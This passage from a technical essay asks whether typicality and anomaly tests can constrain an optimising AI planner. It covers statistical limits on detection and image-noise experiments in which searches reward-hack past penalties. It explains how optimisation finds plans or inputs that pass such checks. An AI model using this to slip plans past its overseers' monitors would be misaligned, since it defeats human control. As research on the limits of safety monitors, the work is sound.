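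The last of those worries has an exact version. Let T be the set of plans that pass some typicality constraint, and let u be the score that measures how well a plan achieves the goal. Suppose a program of L bits can decide whether a plan is in T. A slightly longer program can then go through all the plans, keep those in T, and print the one with the highest score. (If there is a tie, it prints the first in alphabetical order.) Call this best plan x*. Since the program describes x* completely,

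$$K(x^*\mid P,u) \le L + c$$

and therefore

$$d(x^*\mid P,u) \ge -\log_2 P(x^*) - L - c$$

In the server example, the surprisal band accepted plans of 125 to 155 bits. If L and c add up to 60 bits, the best plan in the band has a deficiency of at least 65 bits, and a random plan has a deficiency that large with probability at most $2^{-65}$. A universal test given the goal as background would reject the best plan under any sensible limit. This is true even when the best plan is harmless, so if the quickest way to free 50 gigabytes is to delete one obsolete disk image, the test would reject that too.

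Building the universal test into the constraint doesn't help. Suppose T contains only plans whose deficiency, given the goal, is below 20 bits. This set still has a best member, but if that plan's surprisal is large, no short program can find it. A short program that found it would also be a short description of it, so the plan's deficiency would be above 20 bits and it wouldn't be in T. More generally, if a planner uses no randomness and its program has L bits, every plan it produces has a deficiency of at least the plan's surprisal minus L, minus a constant. A planner can avoid this bound only by using random bits, for example by sampling from the base.

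The last bound is vacuous for a large neural network, which is billions of bits long, unless the test has the network as background. But the test can reject a very good plan without the network. "Scores higher than all but a fraction $2^{-k}$ of ordinary plans" is a short description given the base and the goal, and the feature is rare by definition. If the description and the constant take 40 bits, a limit of 20 bits on deficiency rejects every plan in the top $2^{-60}$ of the base. The limit on deficiency also limits how strongly the planner can have selected for its goal, whatever method it used.

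Comparing a plan only with successful plans easily fixes part of this problem, because success itself no longer counts as a rare feature. But being the best of the successful plans is still rare.

The designer could also leave the goal out of the test's background. The description of x* would then have to include the goal, and if that takes 500 bits, a plan with 140 bits of surprisal can pass. But many goals are much shorter. "The most free disk space" takes few bits to describe once the test has a model of the server, which it needs to detect unusual damage.

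## What no test can detect without assumptions about the danger

The universal test favours features with short descriptions, which is itself an assumption about the oddities that matter. Four results from statistics and machine learning imply that every test needs such an assumption.

In a small example, a designer lists 100 features of a plan, from money spent to files deleted, and rescales them so that, across ordinary plans, each follows a standard bell curve independently of the others. A fault in the agent then shifts the features' averages without changing their spread. The table shows the share of faulty plans that each test catches at a false alarm rate of 1%.

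| What the test limits | Money up by 2 standard deviations | Files deleted up by 2 | All 100 features up by 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money alone | 37% | 1% | 2% |
| The largest of the 100 features | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| The sum of their squares | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Their plain sum | 2% | 2% | 37% |

The test on money catches a fair share of overspending, but it catches excess deletions no more often than it rejects ordinary plans. The tests that treat all 100 features alike respond weakly to every kind of deviation. The plain sum is narrower than it looks, because it targets one pattern, in which every feature drifts upwards together.

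### A fixed budget of sensitivity

No cleverer test avoids this trade-off, as Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved. He considers data that follow bell curves, with a danger that shifts the average by some amount t in some direction. A direction can be a single feature or a fixed combination of features. The power of a test is the share of dangerous cases it catches. For any test with a false alarm rate of α, any set of mutually perpendicular directions i and any maximum shift K,

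$$\sum_i \Big(\max_{|t|\le K} \big|\text{power}_i(t) - \alpha\big|\Big)^2 \;\le\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(e^{K^2}-1)$$

With a false alarm rate of 1% and shifts of up to 2 standard deviations, the right-hand side is 0.53. The test on money has a detection rate 36 percentage points above its false alarm rate, which uses up 0.13 of this limit, so no test can do that well on more than four of the 100 features. A test that treats all the features equally can catch at most 8.3% of the faulty plans. Limiting the largest feature already catches 5%, so another such test could improve on it by only about 3 percentage points.

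The proof uses the ratio of each outcome's probability with the danger to its probability without it. Among ordinary plans, this ratio has an average of 1 and a variance of $e^{t^2}-1$, and the ratios for perpendicular directions are independent. A test's gain in one direction is the covariance between its verdict (1 for reject, 0 for accept) and the ratio for that direction. The inequality follows because the verdict has a variance of at most α(1 − α) and its squared correlations with independent quantities add up to at most 1.

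Janssen concludes that every test is nearly useless outside a limited number of directions. He states that the number of directions in which the gain exceeds ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, but his proof bounds the square of the gain, so it only supports a limit proportional to 1/ε².

Collecting more data doesn't remove the trade-off. If someone reviews 16 plans together, an average shift of half a standard deviation is as easy to detect as a shift of 2 standard deviations in a single plan, but the larger sample helps the test on money and the broad tests equally. Janssen proved the inequality for samples of any size, with shifts scaled in this way.

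When the shift is as large as 4 standard deviations, the budget is about 88,000, so it doesn't restrict a test of 100 features. The limit on the largest feature then catches 61% of the faulty plans, compared with 95% for the limit on money. A test that must also cover every combination of the features needs bigger shifts. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, found that the shift needed by the best even-handed test grows as the fourth root of the number of dimensions. To catch 75% of faulty plans, the limit on money needs a shift of 3 standard deviations, while the sum of squares needs about 7 with 100 features and about 21 with 10,000.

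Standard tests also miss some real departures from the predicted distribution. *On the statistical analysis of grouped data* (2024) gives three examples for Pearson's chi-squared, the textbook test of whether counts match their predicted frequencies. In these examples, over 100,000 simulations, the test detected a real departure about 5% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. The paper accepts that scientists may choose such a test if it is powerful against the few alternatives they care about.

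### Dangers that leave the score unchanged

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a limit that, unlike Janssen's, does not loosen as the danger gets larger. It applies to any test that scores plans one at a time, even with perfect knowledge of the base distribution. If different plans can have the same score within some range of scores that the base produces with positive probability, then there is another distribution of plans that the test rejects at exactly its false alarm rate, wherever the designer sets the cutoffs.

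We can construct it by drawing a score from the base's distribution and then choosing among the plans with that score in different proportions than the base would. The scores have the same distribution as under the base, so the test rejects just as often.

In the example, an ordinary plan's 100 squared features add up to about 100. Suppose a faulty agent keeps that total but puts all of it into files deleted. Its plans are about 10 standard deviations above average in deletions and exactly average in everything else, yet the sum-of-squares test still rejects only 1% of them. For these bell curves, surprisal depends only on the sum of squares, so a surprisal band does no better. The limit on the largest feature would catch nearly all of these plans, but it would rarely catch an agent that raised all 100 features to match the largest one in an ordinary plan, typically about 2.5 standard deviations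 above average.

Giving every plan a different score would violate the assumption but wouldn't help much. Once the designer fixes the limits, each plan either passes or fails, and an agent can change the proportions of plans within each group without changing the rejection rate.

The theorem concerns distributions that differ from the base, and many of those differences are harmless, such as handling files in alphabetical order. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that anyone who designs or compares tests must specify which alternatives matter.

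They apply the same criticism to the typical set, which Wang and colleagues, among others, had used to explain why image models assign high probability to some unfamiliar pictures. Their argument also works for the 16 tosses of the unfair coin. If we take the sequences with 10 to 14 heads, remove one that has 12 heads, and add the sequence that is all heads, the new set has the same number of members and its total probability is almost one percentage point higher. So a designer who rejects all heads has to justify it by arguing that the number of heads matters, because the new set is just as small as the typical set and slightly more probable.

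Zhang and colleagues blame the image failures on errors in the models. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar pictures and 100 strange ones that should have a probability of zero. A model that wrongly moves 0.01% of the probability onto the strange pictures makes each of them slightly more probable than a familiar one. The usual measure of a model's quality, its average surprisal on familiar pictures, would barely change, so it wouldn't reveal the error. A designer who uses a language model as the base should expect errors like this.

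This explanation assumes that the strange pictures are impossible under the familiar distribution. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this, because adding even slight random noise to the pictures would make the two collections overlap. Overlap is hard to avoid for plans, because a language model gives almost any text some probability and people's ordinary plans sometimes end in disaster. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no test is free of errors when the two distributions overlap.

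### Changing the units

A plan 10 standard deviations out looks extreme partly because the designer measures in standard deviations. Le Lan and Dinh assume a continuous base whose density is positive throughout a convex region. They let someone choose any continuous target s(x), as long as it stays above some positive number, and prove that a reversible change of coordinates makes the density at each point equal to that target. Only one coordinate has to change. With a single feature, the new coordinate is

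$$z = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt$$

where p is the original density. The formula stretches the scale wherever p is larger than the target and squeezes it wherever p is smaller.

When s is 1, the density is uniform and a surprisal check accepts every plan. Replacing each measurement in the 100-feature test with its percentile rank produces this uniform density. If the measurements were instead expressed in standard deviations, the same check would reject a plan that is 12 standard deviations from the mean in deletions and ordinary in everything else.

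Requiring the distribution to have a particular shape, such as a bell curve, doesn't help, because a normal point and an anomalous one can still swap densities. To make the swap, Le Lan and Dinh first convert the distribution to a uniform one and rescale it so that a disc fits around both points. Then they rotate the inside of the disc, by a half turn where the points lie and by less and less towards the edge. Rotation preserves area, so the distribution is still uniform, and they can convert it back to its original shape.

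The limit on spending rules out the same plans whatever units money is measured in, but only because the designer has already decided that the danger is high spending rather than moderate spending.

Le Lan and Dinh suggest scoring points by a ratio of two densities, p(x)/q(x), where q describes how anomalies are distributed. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. If q is right and the test sets a limit on this ratio, no other test with the same false alarm rate catches more anomalies. For a fault that raises spending by 2 standard deviations, the ratio depends only on spending, so the best test uses spending alone. Using surprisal alone amounts to choosing a uniform q, which assumes that dangers are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the designer used.

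### Learning from ordinary plans alone

So far, the designer has known the base exactly. In practice, a designer has only a sample of ordinary plans, and usually no examples of the danger. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied what an algorithm can learn from such a sample. In their setup, a situation pairs a distribution of ordinary items with a distribution of strange ones. Detection is learnable for a collection of situations if a single algorithm, given enough ordinary items, gets close in every situation to the lowest error rate that its class of rules allows there. The guaranteed closeness must depend only on the sample size. The error rate counts both false alarms and misses, weighted by how common the strange items are.

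If the collection includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any class with at least two ways of dividing items into ordinary and strange. Overlap between ordinary and strange items is enough to cause this. Suppose faulty plans spend, on average, 2 standard deviations more than ordinary ones. If half of all plans are faulty, the spending limit that produces the fewest errors is 1 standard deviation above the ordinary average. If 1% are faulty, it is 3.3 standard deviations above. The algorithm learns from the same ordinary plans in both situations, so it has no basis for choosing between the two limits.

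Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable if the class of rules has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. The proof also requires that, for any given item, some rule in the class can reject it, and that there is no cap on how many items a rule can accept. For ordinary neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible items is finite, and then only with a large enough network. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar limits for the AUROC and advises against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

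Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result. They show that detection can be impossible even when ordinary and strange items don't overlap and the algorithm can use any rule and sample for as long as it needs. After any finite sample, an item that hasn't appeared yet could be either ordinary or strange. If half of the test items are strange, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 25%.

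In principle, this result does not apply to plans of limited length, because there are only finitely many of them. But the server example has about $10^{48}$ possible plans, and without further assumptions a cautious algorithm can accept only plans it has already seen. Random 80-step plans almost never repeat, so the algorithm would reject nearly every new plan.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that some prior knowledge can make detection possible. Suppose the designer knows that every strange item is more than some distance τ from every ordinary one. The algorithm can then safely accept anything within τ of an ordinary example, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all ordinary items. If the designer also knows how widely the ordinary items spread, there is a sample size that always suffices. Knowing a limit on how sharply either density can change helps in much the same way.

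A known gap is most useful when there are few features. If each feature's range is five gaps wide, the examples have to cover about 125 regions with three features, but about $10^{70}$ with 100 features. The designer also has to choose the features that define distance, and poison and salt can be very close if those features are weight, price and colour.

Updating the limits after deployment raises another problem, which *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) formalizes with two indistinguishable worlds. Suppose 1% of ordinary plans used to exceed the limit on money, and now about 6% of plans do. In the first world, prices have risen and all the plans are still ordinary. In the second, 5% of the plans come from a faulty agent whose spending looks just like the top 1% of ordinary spending. The records are identical, so no automatic procedure can tell the worlds apart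 unless somebody labels some plans. Raising the limit enough to restore a 1% false alarm rate in the first world would catch only 17% of the faulty plans in the second.

### Are real dangers arbitrary?

Unlike an arbitrary distribution built to defeat a test, a plan that does enormous harm will usually consume a lot of resources, affect many people or systems, or make changes that nobody can undo. A designer can use this knowledge without a list of specific dangers, and the example suggests that it is valuable. Suppose the designer replaces the 100 features with three broad ones and divides the 1% false alarm rate equally among them.

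| What the designer knows | Number of limits | Caught at a shift of 2 | Caught at a shift of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The danger is overspending | 1 | 37% | 95% |
| The danger is one of three broad kinds | 3 | 24% | 90% |
| The danger is on a list of 100 features | 100 | 5% | 61% |
| Nothing, and the danger affects no tested feature | Any number | 1% | 1% |

Knowing the general kind of danger is almost as good as knowing the danger itself, especially when the shift is large. A catastrophe should shift at least one broad feature by far more than 4 standard deviations, provided the designer can predict the plan's effects.

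Particle physicists have this kind of partial knowledge when they look for new particles of unknown mass. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that no single statistic is best for every possible mass, which is a reason to use several search strategies with complementary assumptions. Grosso and Letizia (2024), in *Multiple testing for signal-agnostic searches of new physics with machine learning*, found that combining differently tuned tests generally came close to the best single test and responded more evenly to different anomalies. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) similarly recommends evaluating detectors within groups of applications that share features such as the type of anomaly, instead of looking for a single best detector overall.

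The benefit depends on choosing the right kinds. *Finite-Sample Calibration and Power Benchmarks in Two-Sample Random-Integration Tests* (2026) analyses a test that checks for a difference only within directions chosen beforehand. Its power improves if those directions contain the whole difference, but the test misses any part outside them. In the example, if half of the squared shift of 2 falls on a feature the designer left out, the three limits catch about 10% of the faulty plans instead of 24%.

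Some serious harms are small on all three broad features. A burrito with a few grams of poison costs about the same as any other burrito and affects one diner. The diner's death is irreversible, but so is chopping an onion, and a test that counts irreversible changes adds only one for the death. For the test to give deaths more weight, someone must specify that they matter more than other irreversible changes, and the test also needs a model of the world that predicts what the poison will do.

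The designer can add injury to people as a fourth kind. With four limits instead of three, the share caught at a shift of 4 falls only from 90% to 88%, and with ten limits it is still 82%. The difficulty is thinking of the kinds to include, because a leaked password or a changed digit in a prescription could do serious damage without any unusual spending or immediate injury.

Broad limits are therefore a better defence against large disasters than against small, severe harms. The poison that kills one diner stays within the usual range for the number of people affected, even if every prediction is correct. A few grams of a contagious pathogen weigh no more than the poison, but if the model predicts an epidemic, the plan falls far outside that range.

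## What happens when a search optimises against the constraint

In most experiments on typicality tests, researchers did not choose the strange inputs for their ability to pass. Photographs of house numbers, for example, fooled image models by accident. A planner that returns the highest-scoring plan among those that pass is a harder case, because if plans that pass through some weakness in the test also score highly, the search will tend to find them.

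The closest experiments to this situation use image generators. Researchers search for the input noise that produces the highest-scoring image, and penalise noise that looks atypical. They know the noise's base distribution exactly, so a failure can't come from a poor model of ordinary noise.

### Steering a picture through its noise

Diffusion models turn random noise into a picture, either gradually or, in some newer versions, in a single step. The noise is a list of D numbers, each an independent draw from a standard bell curve. For a given prompt, the noise determines the picture, so someone who wants a better picture can leave the model alone and change the numbers. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, describe the procedure:

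1. Draw the noise z at random.
2. Generate the picture and compute its reward, such as a neural network's estimate of how attractive people would find it.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in z would affect the reward.
4. Move all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the reward, and go back to step 2.

When a search optimises an image model's noise without a constraint, the reward rises but the picture often gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking. A typicality penalty addresses cases where the noise drifts away from anything in the model's training data and the model stops producing its normal kind of picture. Sometimes, though, ordinary pictures can score highly because of a flaw in the reward, and the penalty doesn't help with that.

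The surprisal of the noise, using density in place of probability, is

$$s(z) = \frac{D}{2}\log_2(2\pi) + \frac{\|z\|^2}{2\ln 2}$$

where ‖z‖ is the norm, or length, of the list (the square root of the sum of the squares). As in the earlier bell-curve examples, fixing the norm fixes the surprisal. FLUX, a widely used image model, takes 65,536 numbers. Genuine noise for it has a norm of about 256, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. A list of zeros has the highest density of all, but its surprisal is 181 standard deviations below the average. When Tang and colleagues gave such a list to the model Stable Diffusion, the picture showed nothing recognisable.

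A surprisal band excludes the all-zeros sample but accepts a checkerboard of +1 and −1. The squares of the checkerboard's values add up to exactly 65,536, the average for genuine noise, so its surprisal is typical even though it has no randomness.

Gilmer and colleagues had already shown in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) that a search can find errors even among points with the correct norm. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on millions of random points, but a search that stayed on one of the spheres could still find points it got wrong. If errors cover a millionth of a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, at least half of all points on the sphere are within about 0.21 of an error, while two random points are typically 1.4 apart. A search therefore doesn't have to move far to reach an error, even though random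 sampling almost never finds one.

### Penalising the norm

The early repairs penalised noise whose norm differed from the expected value, which amounts to a soft version of a surprisal band. Samuel and colleagues introduced such a penalty in 2023, and Eyring and colleagues applied it to one-step image models in 2024 with their method ReNO.

In *ORIGEN*, Min, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested ReNO on making objects in a picture face a chosen direction, using a network that estimates orientation to supply the reward. ReNO got within 22.5 degrees of the target 80% of the time for pictures of one object and 48% of the time for pictures of several. Their own method reached 87% and 69% with the same image model and number of steps, and its pictures also matched the prompts better. They argue that the norm penalty leaves a search prone to getting stuck at a poor solution and drifting away from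 realistic pictures.

In its basic form, their method replaces the penalty with fresh noise:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \sqrt{1-\gamma}\,z + \gamma\eta\,\nabla r(z) + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\epsilon$$

Here ∇r is the direction that raises the reward, γ and η set the step sizes, and ε is a new random draw. If the reward is flat, the update shrinks the old noise by exactly enough to offset the new noise, so typical noise stays typical. The new draws gradually remove every kind of pattern, including kinds nobody has thought to test for. They also stop the search from settling on the best picture, so this method limits both how hard the search selects and what it can return.

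### The black duck

Tang and colleagues kept the penalty approach but tested more than the norm. They cut the noise into m short pieces of k numbers each, usually pairs, and measure the norm of the average piece. For genuine noise, the chance that this exceeds M is at most

$$2e^{-mM^2/(2k)}$$

A similar bound applies to the covariance of the pieces, where each number should have a variance of 1 and no correlation with the others. Genuine noise looks the same in any order, so both tests are repeated on 100 random shuffles of the list, and the lowest bound is the typicality score.

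To provoke a failure, they asked Stable Diffusion for a "black duck" and used the picture's average brightness as the reward. By about step 20, the duck looked blue and the typicality score had fallen almost to zero. After 50 steps, the duck was white.

They then added the logarithms of the bounds to the reward, so that atypical noise lowered the score. Over 1,000 random starts with prompts for black animals and a reward for brightness, the penalty made the pictures brighten slightly more slowly and match their prompts better throughout. The penalty had the same effect when they asked for white animals and rewarded darkness. When the reward came from networks trained on human preferences, the noise drifted less without a penalty, and they used a penalty one tenth as strong. They recommend tuning the penalty's strength for each reward and prompt. This would be awkward for the designer of a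 plan constraint, because the right strength depends on how strongly the reward pulls the search towards strange inputs.

Some of the penalised pictures had pure white or pure black backgrounds. Tang and colleagues present this as a benefit, because the base model can't produce such backgrounds from a prompt alone. But it is a warning for anyone relying on typicality, because noise that looked fairly ordinary produced pictures the model would hardly ever produce by chance.

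Shuffling also makes the tests miss a checkerboard of +1s and −1s, because only the arrangement of its values is strange and shuffling destroys that arrangement. The shuffled values look random, with an average of zero, a variance of 1 and almost no correlation between neighbours, so they pass both the mean test and the covariance test.

### Moments and a power spectrum

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) compares penalties by manually setting FLUX's noise to a checkerboard, then adjusting the noise values to reduce each penalty for up to 10,000 steps, with no reward involved. Penalties on the norm, on the kurtosis (which depends on the average fourth power), and on the mean and variance (using KL divergence) all improved the overall distribution of values but left a strong checkerboard. The penalty from Tang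 and colleagues did better, though some structure was still visible and the resulting picture had unnatural textures.

The three simple penalties fail because each depends only on which values occur in the list, not where they occur, so two squares with the same value always get the same adjustment. In exact arithmetic, all the black squares therefore stay equal to one another, as do all the white ones, and the penalty can change the checkerboard's contrast but can't break up the pattern.

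This also shows that penalising a statistic may not fix a fault that measuring it would detect. The average fourth power is 1 for the checkerboard and about 3 for genuine noise, a gap of roughly 50 standard deviations. A kurtosis test would therefore reject the checkerboard, but the penalty still gives the search no way to repair it.

Hwang and colleagues combined penalties on the mean and the average square with one on the power spectrum. A Fourier transform splits the list into waves of different frequencies, and in genuine noise no frequency dominates. They put the frequencies into groups of 16 and penalise

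$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{B\in\mathcal{B}}\left|\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k\in B}\frac{|\hat z_k|}{\sqrt D} - 0.875\right|$$

where ẑ_k is the strength of frequency k, $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of groups, and 0.875 is close to the average strength in genuine noise. Penalising each frequency separately would have pushed them all towards the same strength and removed the natural variation, which is why they used groups.

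The combined penalty turned the checkerboard into something that looked like noise and produced a clean picture. The researchers then optimised FLUX's noise for an aesthetic score over 500 steps and had two other networks, ImageReward and HPSv2, score the pictures independently. Higher is better in every column.

| Penalty | Aesthetic score (optimised) | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
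| No optimisation | 5.99 | 0.830 | 0.296 |
| None | 8.11 | 0.346 | 0.264 |
| Mean and variance (KL) | 8.14 | 0.423 | 0.274 |
| Kurtosis | 8.05 | 0.804 | 0.292 |
| Norm (ReNO) | 8.15 | 0.775 | 0.288 |
| Mean and covariance (Tang and colleagues) | 8.08 | 0.638 | 0.283 |
| Moments and spectrum (Hwang and colleagues) | 8.44 | 0.840 | 0.293 |

Unpenalised optimisation raised the aesthetic score by about a third and cut ImageReward by more than half. With the combined penalty, the aesthetic score rose further and the independent scores stayed close to their starting values.

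In the table, adding statistics to the penalty did not always improve the result. The covariance penalty tests more statistics than the norm penalty but did worse on both independent scores. The KL and norm penalties control nearly the same property, but their ImageReward scores differ widely. The form of a penalty evidently matters as much as the statistics in it.

A search also does less damage when its reward is closer to what people want. When Hwang and colleagues optimised PickScore, a reward that measures how well a picture fits its prompt and how good it looks, both independent scores rose even with no penalty.

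Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that a low penalty doesn't guarantee genuine Gaussian noise. For example, their penalty can't distinguish the checkerboard from genuine noise. They shuffle the list before computing the spectrum, and a shuffled checkerboard has an ordinary spectrum. Its spectral penalty averages about 0.09, the same as for genuine noise, and its mean and average square are exactly right.

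It still removed the pattern, probably because each new shuffle pushes the numbers in an essentially random direction. Over thousands of steps, these pushes would replace the checkerboard with noise, much as the fresh draws do in ORIGEN. If so, some of the method's success comes from adding randomness to the search, and a designer who used the same formula as a pass-or-fail test would not get that benefit.

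### Longer lists of statistics

*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) argues that penalties can fail once the search finds shortcuts. Its method instead adjusts each update before applying it to the noise, replacing the direction that raises the reward with the nearest direction that itself looks like noise. In every block of 16 frequencies, the new direction's strengths must have the sum and the sum of squares expected of noise. On FLUX, the method reached an aesthetic score similar to the combined penalty's in 30% of the time.

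For 65,536 numbers, that comes to 4,096 conditions on each update. The search can still move in 61,440 dimensions, and the conditions don't apply to the noise.

A simple reward shows why a longer list of tests may never be enough. Suppose the reward measures how far the noise extends in one particular direction, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over random draws. If the noise must have a norm of 256, the highest possible reward is also 256, and the search reaches it by pointing all the noise in that direction. If the direction is "every number higher", the numbers in the winning noise are all equal, and a test of the mean rejects it.

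But suppose somebody picked the direction by drawing 65,536 random numbers. The winning list is then those same numbers, slightly rescaled. Its mean, covariance, kurtosis and spectrum are ordinary because it is practically a random draw. Unless a test uses the direction, if genuine noise nearly always passes it, this list nearly always will too, even though its reward is 256 standard deviations above the average. The universal test had the same limitation, since it could detect the best plan only if it was given the goal.

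Real rewards aren't random directions. Optimising for brightness pushed the noise into patterns that fairly simple statistics could detect. But a reward computed by a large neural network may well be highest for noise with no simple pattern, and then adding statistics about the noise would help little.

### Ordinary noise and unusual pictures

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that constraining the noise is the wrong approach. They prove that two noise lists can be very close and still produce very different pictures. This is a weaker objection to typicality than it sounds, because a typicality constraint doesn't require the noise to stay near its starting point. Two independent random draws are far apart, and both normally produce acceptable pictures.

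Their measurements are more worrying. They optimised an aesthetic score with the method of Tang and colleagues, and compared the results with 900 unoptimised pictures for the same 45 prompts. The CMMD, a measure of distance between two collections of pictures, was 0.281 for that method and 0.063 for their own. When the reward was darkness, the older method could produce an almost black picture without the white cat in the prompt. When the reward was a small file size, the picture became nearly blank.

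A general fact about KL divergence helps to interpret this drift. If M is the fixed calculation that turns noise into pictures, Q is the distribution of optimised noise and P is the distribution of genuine noise, then

$$D\big(M(Q)\,\|\,M(P)\big) \le D(Q\,\|\,P)$$

By this measure, the pictures can't drift further from the base than the noise does. So if the pictures have changed, the noise must have changed at least as much, in ways the penalty didn't measure. Constraining the whole distribution of the noise, rather than just a few of its statistics, would protect the pictures.

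MIRA penalises an estimate of how far the distribution of pictures has moved from the one the original noise would have given. In one study, 100 participants preferred its pictures to the older method's in 80% of comparisons. With a larger image model and a different reward, the figure was only 56%. MIRA also reached lower aesthetic scores, so some of its advantage comes from optimising less. Still, it makes sense to apply the constraint to the pictures if they are what people care about.

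### Searching for accidents that could happen

In robotics, researchers have used typicality penalties when searching for bad outcomes. A video world model predicts what a camera will show after a robot or car takes certain actions. Most of its predictions are uneventful, so a rare accident is easy to miss. In *STRESSDREAM*, Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) optimise the model's noise to produce a described event, such as coffee beans spilling, while trying to keep the prediction plausible. A separate model, which takes video and text as input, scores whether the event occurs.

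They found a norm penalty too weak for these models, one of which takes 921,600 numbers, and used three terms:

$$-\big(\|z\|-\sqrt D\big)^2, \qquad -\frac{1}{k}\big\|\hat\Sigma - I\big\|_F^2, \qquad -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat p_b-\bar p)^2$$

The norm term keeps the surprisal typical. The isotropy term compares Σ̂, the covariance of short, shuffled pieces, with the identity matrix I. The spectrum term divides the frequencies into B bands and penalises differences between each band's average power, p̂_b, and the average over all bands, p̄. Seo and colleagues compute the spectrum without shuffling, so this term would detect the checkerboard, which has all its power at one frequency. A list of +1 and −1 in pseudorandom order would satisfy all three terms, but a check on the entries' fourth powers would detect it.

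They also enforce the norm directly. For the largest model, they rescale the list whenever its norm is more than 3 away from the target of 960. The search runs for only 10 or 20 steps. They turn off momentum, a common way to speed up optimisation, because its accumulated updates easily push the noise out of the typical range.

Tests on a simulated car with unreliable steering compared predictions with the truth. At each moment, the steering had a 20% chance of turning the car the wrong way. Across 5,000 test cases, the search with all the terms found most of the possible crashes and seldom produced impossible ones, whereas the search without the terms produced many. With a model of a real robot arm, the search detected 94% of failures, compared with 54% for random sampling.

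The penalties didn't seem to push the search into producing unrealistic videos. A driving model that had never trained on collisions couldn't produce one even when the search optimised for it, and the robot model didn't show coffee spilling from a closed bag. But Seo and colleagues warn that the event score can rise without any meaningful change in the video, and that "plausible" only means plausible under the model. If the model has learned the wrong physics, typical noise will produce wrong predictions.

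This experiment is the most encouraging one for someone designing a typicality constraint, because it shows that a handful of statistics can keep a short search within what is possible under a model. It is also uncomfortable, because the search was meant to find accidents and found them within those limits.

### From noise to plans

A plan's text corresponds to the noise, and its effects correspond to the picture. A constraint on surprisal and step counts is like a penalty on noise, so the drift that Zhai and colleagues measured is another reason to test predicted effects. A designer can check directly whether the files still exist, just as a person can check whether the duck is black. If a neural network does the checking, however, the search may also find plans that the network misjudges.

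Statistics are much less precise for plans than for noise. In the server example, a plan of 80 steps should include 10 rentals, with a standard deviation of 3. A limit of two standard deviations lets the search add about 6 rentals, which is 59% more than expected. In a plan of 65,536 steps, the same limit would allow only 2% more. A search therefore has much more room within the normal range of each statistic when plans are short, even before it looks for untested features.

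If the base is a language model, a search can also exploit the model's errors about which plans are ordinary.

On the other hand, searching over plans is usually harder. The image methods calculate how each of the 65,536 numbers affects the reward and adjust them all at once. Words are discrete, so a planner can't make the same smooth adjustments. Writing 100 plans and picking the best applies far less optimisation pressure than 500 steps of noise optimisation. Reinforcement learning restores that pressure because it adjusts the planner over thousands of rounds. If passing the constraint is part of the reward, the planner gradually learns what passes.

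Most of these experiments also used penalties, which let the search trade some typicality for more reward. A typicality constraint would prevent that trade by rejecting any plan that crosses a fixed limit, but where the limit is set still matters. In the duck experiment, a limit at a typicality score of zero would have stopped the search at about step 20, when the duck was already blue.

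## Limiting how hard the plan is selected instead of testing the plan

In the noise experiments, a long search usually found whatever the statistics didn't measure. A designer can respond by limiting the search itself, most simply by drawing a modest number of plans at random from the base and using the best one. This needs no list of features, and it limits the probability of every danger, including those nobody has thought of.

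### Multiplying a danger by at most N

Let A be any set of plans, such as all those that poison someone. If a system draws N plans from the base and picks one by any rule, the pick can be in A only if at least one of the N is. So

$$\Pr[\text{chosen plan} \in A] \;\le\; 1-(1-P(A))^N \;\le\; N\,P(A)$$

With N = 1,000, a danger with a base probability of one in a million has a probability below one in a thousand after selection. This bound holds even if nobody can recognise the danger and the selection rule is designed to cause harm, because the rule only determines a number from 1 to 1,000, which is about 10 bits of influence.

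By comparison, the typical set in the server example has about $2^{140}$ plans. A search that returns the highest-scoring one gives that plan a probability of 1, whereas the base gave it about $2^{-140}$. The multiplier is $2^{140}$, so the bound doesn't rule out any plan in the set.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, give the exact distribution. If no two plans have the same score, the best of n samples is plan x with probability

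$$F(x)^n - F^-(x)^n$$

where F is the base's probability of a score no higher than x's, and F⁻ is its probability of a strictly lower one. The difference between F and F⁻ is P(x), so the expression is at most nP(x). They also correct a formula that many papers had used for the KL divergence from the base, ln n − (n−1)/n nats. It is only an upper limit. For n = 1,000 it gives 8.5 bits, but if the base has just two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can't exceed 1 bit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a whole family of divergences, and at the strictest end of the family its formula reduces to the factor of n.

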